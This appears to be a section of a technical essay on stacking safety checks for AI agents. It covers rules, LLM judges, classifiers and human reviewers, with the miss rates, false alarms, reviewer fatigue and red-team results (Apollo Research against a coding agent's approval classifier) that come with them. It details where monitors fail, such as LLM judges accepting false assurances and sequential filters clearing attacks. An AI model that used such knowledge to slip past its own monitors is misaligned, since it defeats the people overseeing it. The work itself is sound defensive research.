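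Even then, the rule might make the whole stack harder to attack, because changes that avoid the rule could make the attack more obvious to an LLM or stop it from working. An evaluator could measure this by attacking the LLM alone and then the LLM with the rule, with full knowledge of the rule and the same search budget each time. Repeating both attacks several times would show whether any drop in success exceeds the normal variation between searches.

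## Deciding which check to add and what to claim for the stack

What a new check adds depends on what the stack already misses. When Yang added a fourth LLM judge to three others, it stopped between 0 and 13 of the attacks that the three had missed, depending on which judge came last. The rules stopped between 17 and 28. (Both counts treat a referral to a human as a miss.) A team choosing a check for a stack that blocks an item on any flag can measure this directly:

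1. Run the present stack on labelled attacks and list the ones that get through.
2. Run each candidate on that list and count its new catches.
3. Run each candidate on harmless items that the stack clears and count its new false alarms.
4. Put a price on both, and include the cost of running the check.
5. Repeat the counts for the chosen candidate on items that played no part in the choice.

Suppose the present stack is one judge, Claude Opus, which missed 59 of Yang's 560 attacks when referrals count as catches:

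| Check added to Opus | Share of Opus's misses that it also misses | Attacks that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.5% |
| A second judge, Claude Haiku | 49% | 5.2% |
| Rules | 12% | 1.3% |
| Rules in an unfamiliar setting, if misses are independent | 52.9% | 5.6% |

The last row uses the rules' miss rate in the collection they did not target. That rate is high enough to outweigh the benefit of independence. A team whose agents mostly manage cloud accounts should test candidate checks on attacks against cloud accounts.

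Each added check changes which attacks are still missed, so the team has to count the misses again before adding another. Haiku catches 30 of the 59 attacks that Opus misses. But once the rules are in place, 7 misses remain, and Haiku and Sonnet together would stop 3 of those.

The repeat on new data matters because the best of several candidates often scores well partly by chance. Liu and Gao tried four ways of making an LLM less likely to accept a static analyser's false reports that code is safe. The best one raised detection by 18 percentage points on 83 vulnerable functions, but by 8 points on 66 new ones, a gain that was not statistically significant.

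If the candidate replaces or changes an existing check, the team also has to rerun the attacks that the stack already catches, because the new version may miss some of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test. In auto mode, a classifier rather than the user approves the coding agent's actions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that the classifier missed, and Anthropic strengthened it. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it also missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

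### Combination rules for 100,000 items a day

Suppose a system handles 100,000 items a day, 100 of them attacks. Suppose also that Opus and the rules miss attacks as they did in Yang's pooled data, and that each flags 1% of harmless items. The 1% is an assumption; Opus flagged 4.2% of Yang's harmless actions, but some of those were designed to be hard to clear.

| Arrangement | Attacks that get through | Harmless items blocked automatically, if false alarms are independent | The same, if their phi is 0.3 | Items sent to people |
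|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus alone | 10.5 | 999 | 999 | 0 |
| Block if either flags | 1.3 | 1,988 | 1,691 | 0 |
| Block only if both flag | 22.7 | 10 | 307 | 0 |
| Block if both flag, and send disagreements to people | 1.3 to 22.7 | 10 | 307 | 1,400 to 2,000 |

If false alarms are independent, fewer than 5% of the items blocked under the either-flag rule are attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) traces this back to the problem described in Axelsson's work on base rates, that when attacks are rare, even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms.

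When false alarms are correlated, the either-flag rule flags slightly fewer harmless items, because both checks often flag the same one. But under the both-must-flag rule, false alarms rise from 10 to 307, and the share of blocked items that are attacks falls from 89% to 20%.

A phi of 0.3 is realistic for some pairs of checks. In Yang's test, the rules and a DeepSeek judge each flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions. Six of these were the same actions, where chance would produce about one. All six were ordinary commands that looked like data theft or probing. Each of the other four judges shared at most one false alarm with the rules, so a team has to count shared false alarms for its own pair.

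Adding the rules to Opus and blocking whatever either one flags stops 9.3 more attacks a day than Opus alone. If false alarms are independent, it also blocks 989 more harmless items a day. Ignoring running costs, the addition is worthwhile if a missed attack does more harm than about 107 false alarms. Adding Haiku instead, with the same false-alarm rate as the rules, would stop 5.4 more attacks a day than Opus alone, so the threshold would be about 185.

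These thresholds can change the decision. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) treats the worst kind of missed action as equal to 50 false alarms. At that ratio neither addition would be worth making, and the rules would have to flag fewer than 0.5% of harmless items to be worth adding. Turan chose the ratio instead of measuring it, and a stolen production credential could easily do more harm than 50 false alarms.

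How much a false alarm matters also depends on what happens next. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a blocked agent usually finds another way to do the task, so a false alarm adds one retry. A person gets involved after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm that takes several minutes of an analyst's time is much worse.

The same article gives measured costs for running one check after another. A fast LLM filter examines each action that simpler permission rules have not already allowed, and a slower stage reconsiders only what the filter flags:

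| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed (52 tested) | Synthetic data theft missed (1,000 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removed 95% of the false alarms. It also cleared about 11% of the real dangerous actions that the filter had caught, though this estimate is rough because it is based on only 52 actions. For an agent that can retry, the filter's false alarms might be tolerable, but the extra misses might not be.

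Letting an LLM make the final decision doesn't always reduce false alarms. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, having the LLM decide after the static analyser had finished removed no additional false alarms and lost some confirmed bugs.

Where checks read different evidence, a rule can count sources instead of flags, which worked better than any vote in Zanolini's payment test.

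### How much people can review

Sending disagreements to human reviewers works only if the reviewers catch the attacks. In the example with independent false alarms, they would see about 2,000 items a day, of which 21 are attacks. At five minutes per item, the review would take 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

Few security teams have that capacity to spare. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) reports that the median organisation gets roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest gets nearly 1,000. *SherAgent* (2026) reports that hundreds of high-priority alerts a day still need investigation after filtering. Unfiltered volumes can be far higher. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from one security centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks.

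Anthropic measured what people catch when approval prompts interrupt other work. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study through a research vendor, and one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also ran the auto mode classifier on the same commands. The published counts give this table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected** | 137 | 6 |
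| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. But the testers caught only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so adding them to the classifier would have cut the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%.

The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and they were not protecting their own code. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it doesn't report how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, most of the 116 misses may be repeats. Analysts who review alerts full-time would probably do better.

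In the daily example, the disagreement rule would let through fewer attacks than Opus alone only if reviewers caught at least 57% of the attacks they saw. If they caught 13.6%, as the testers did, about 20 attacks a day would get through, compared with 10.5 for Opus alone.

Reviewers also become less careful as they repeat the task. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), people reviewing code written by AI agents approved more of it over time and commented 28% less. Some of that may be justified trust, though we might expect reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents to keep inspecting the code as closely as before.

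Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Making prompts more informative might therefore help as much as reducing their number.

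Turan simulated the effect of overload on a set of 125 mostly difficult agent actions. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%:

| Reviews before fatigue | Best share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if every action is referred |
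|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The result follows from the assumed fatigue, as Turan acknowledges, so the percentages don't predict what real reviewers would miss. But they do show why a team should set a daily limit on referrals and decide in advance what happens to items over the limit. Blocking those items in effect applies the either-flag rule to them, while letting them through applies the both-must-flag rule.

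### When one check affects another

Two checks that show little overlap in their misses when measured separately may miss more of the same things once a team connects them. The team can test for this by changing or hiding the first check's output and seeing whether the second check's misses change.

When an LLM reads a scanner's verdict, running it on the same labelled items with the verdict hidden and then shown measures how seeing the verdict affects joint misses. Assigning verdicts at random tests whether the LLM simply follows them, because a random verdict contains no information about the item. If the LLM misses 40 of 200 attacks randomly marked "clean" and 20 of 200 randomly marked "flagged", the verdict alone accounts for a difference of about 10 percentage points in the miss rate. Randomising the verdicts on harmless items too measures the effect on false alarms.

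Many scanners give reasons as well as a verdict, and the reasons are harder to randomise. Liu and Gao instead compared false notes with true ones about the same operations. In its audits, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. To find out why, Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim in a separate call, and it refuted 79% of the claims in false alarms and 76% of those in false assurances. The model could usually recognise a false assurance when asked to check it, but it seldom checked during audits.

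Asking the LLM for a verdict before it sees the notes may not be enough if it can revise that verdict afterward. In an exploratory comparison, this precaution recovered only 5 points of detection under false assurances, much less than checking each claim separately did. A stack could instead store the first verdict and block the item if either that verdict or the scanner flags it, so that a later assurance can't undo a detection.

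An LLM that runs only on items flagged by a first check misses every attack which that check clears. Running the LLM on every labelled attack, including the cleared ones, shows how many of these missed attacks it would catch. If it catches many, it may be worth running on all traffic.

Sampling live traffic is slower. In the daily example, rules used as the first check would clear about 13 attacks a day. An LLM that examined a random 1% of the cleared items would encounter one of these attacks about once a week. The sample is still useful for finding kinds of attack that the labelled set lacks.

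Suppose a team trains a small classifier on an LLM's past verdicts. Every attack the LLM missed enters the training data as a harmless example. A classifier that learned those labels perfectly would share all the LLM's misses and catch nothing extra, like an antivirus engine that copies another.

The team can train a second version of the classifier on the same items with independent human labels, then run both versions on new attacks that people have labelled. If the two versions have similar overall miss rates but the first shares more misses with the LLM, the LLM's labels are the likely cause of the extra shared misses. If human labels for everything would cost too much, the team could correct the LLM's labelling mistakes in a random half of the attack families, retrain the classifier, and check whether it improves more on new attacks from that half.

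### Wording a claim

A reader needs to know what the tests covered before applying a joint miss rate elsewhere. For the rules and Opus, a report could state:

| What to state | Example from Yang's test |
|---|---|
| Population | 560 harmful agent actions in three collections, all from the project that built the rules |
| Dates and versions | When each check ran; the patched rules; Opus 5 for 62 batches and Opus 4.8 for 50 |
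| What counts as a miss | The gate allows the action or only warns about it; a referral counts as a catch |
| Joint misses | 7 of 560, or 1.3% (95% interval 0.5% to 2.6%) |
| Attacker | Nobody changed the actions in response to the checks |

It should also give the combination rule and the false alarms that the rule produces, which the miss rates don't reveal.

A defensible claim from these data would be: "Seven of 560 harmful actions got past both the rules and Opus, compared with 59 that got past Opus alone. Both figures count referrals to a human as catches. No attacker adapted to the checks, and the rules missed 53% of attacks in the collection they did not target."

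Saying "Our two independent layers stop 99% of attacks on AI agents" would be an overclaim. Yang's planned tests did not establish that the layers are independent. The 99% is the catch rate for one set of actions, and when Yang tried another team's code snippets, more than half got past both the rules and the best judge. "Stop" is also accurate only if a human acts on every referral.

The combined scores that Ramires and colleagues report are another kind of overclaim, because no real rule could achieve them. On one test set, they credit KAVe and GPT-4o together with finding 68 of 84 vulnerable cases while raising 857 false alarms. By their own counts, flagging a case when either tool flags it would find 68 vulnerable cases and raise 1,903 false alarms, while requiring both tools to flag it would find only 42 and raise 857.

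Anthropic reports in one article that the classifier missed 7% of the attacks after the tests with Apollo, and carefully warns that this "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic". It makes a looser claim in its engineering article, that auto mode's two layers, which screen what the agent reads and what it does, "compound". That is plausible, because the second layer never sees the text that may have misled the agent, but Anthropic gives no joint miss rate. Its evidence supports the claim that the layers examine different things. A claim about how much they reduce misses together would need a paired test.

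Any such figure also goes out of date and needs to be measured again, even if the model version has not changed. In Yang's data, Opus 4.8 missed 48 attacks in one collection of verdicts and 72 in another under the same recorded version. Sonnet 4.6's false alarms rose from 6 to 76 of 379 harmless actions. The instructions, the batch size and the way the judges received the actions had changed between collections.

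A report should list the events that would invalidate its figures: a change to the model, prompt, batch size, threshold or rules; a new kind of item; a change in the share of items that the checks send to human reviewers; or a confirmed attack that got past the whole stack. The team should add such an attack to the list of misses for the next round of testing, but shouldn't also treat it as unseen data when testing the check they add to stop it.
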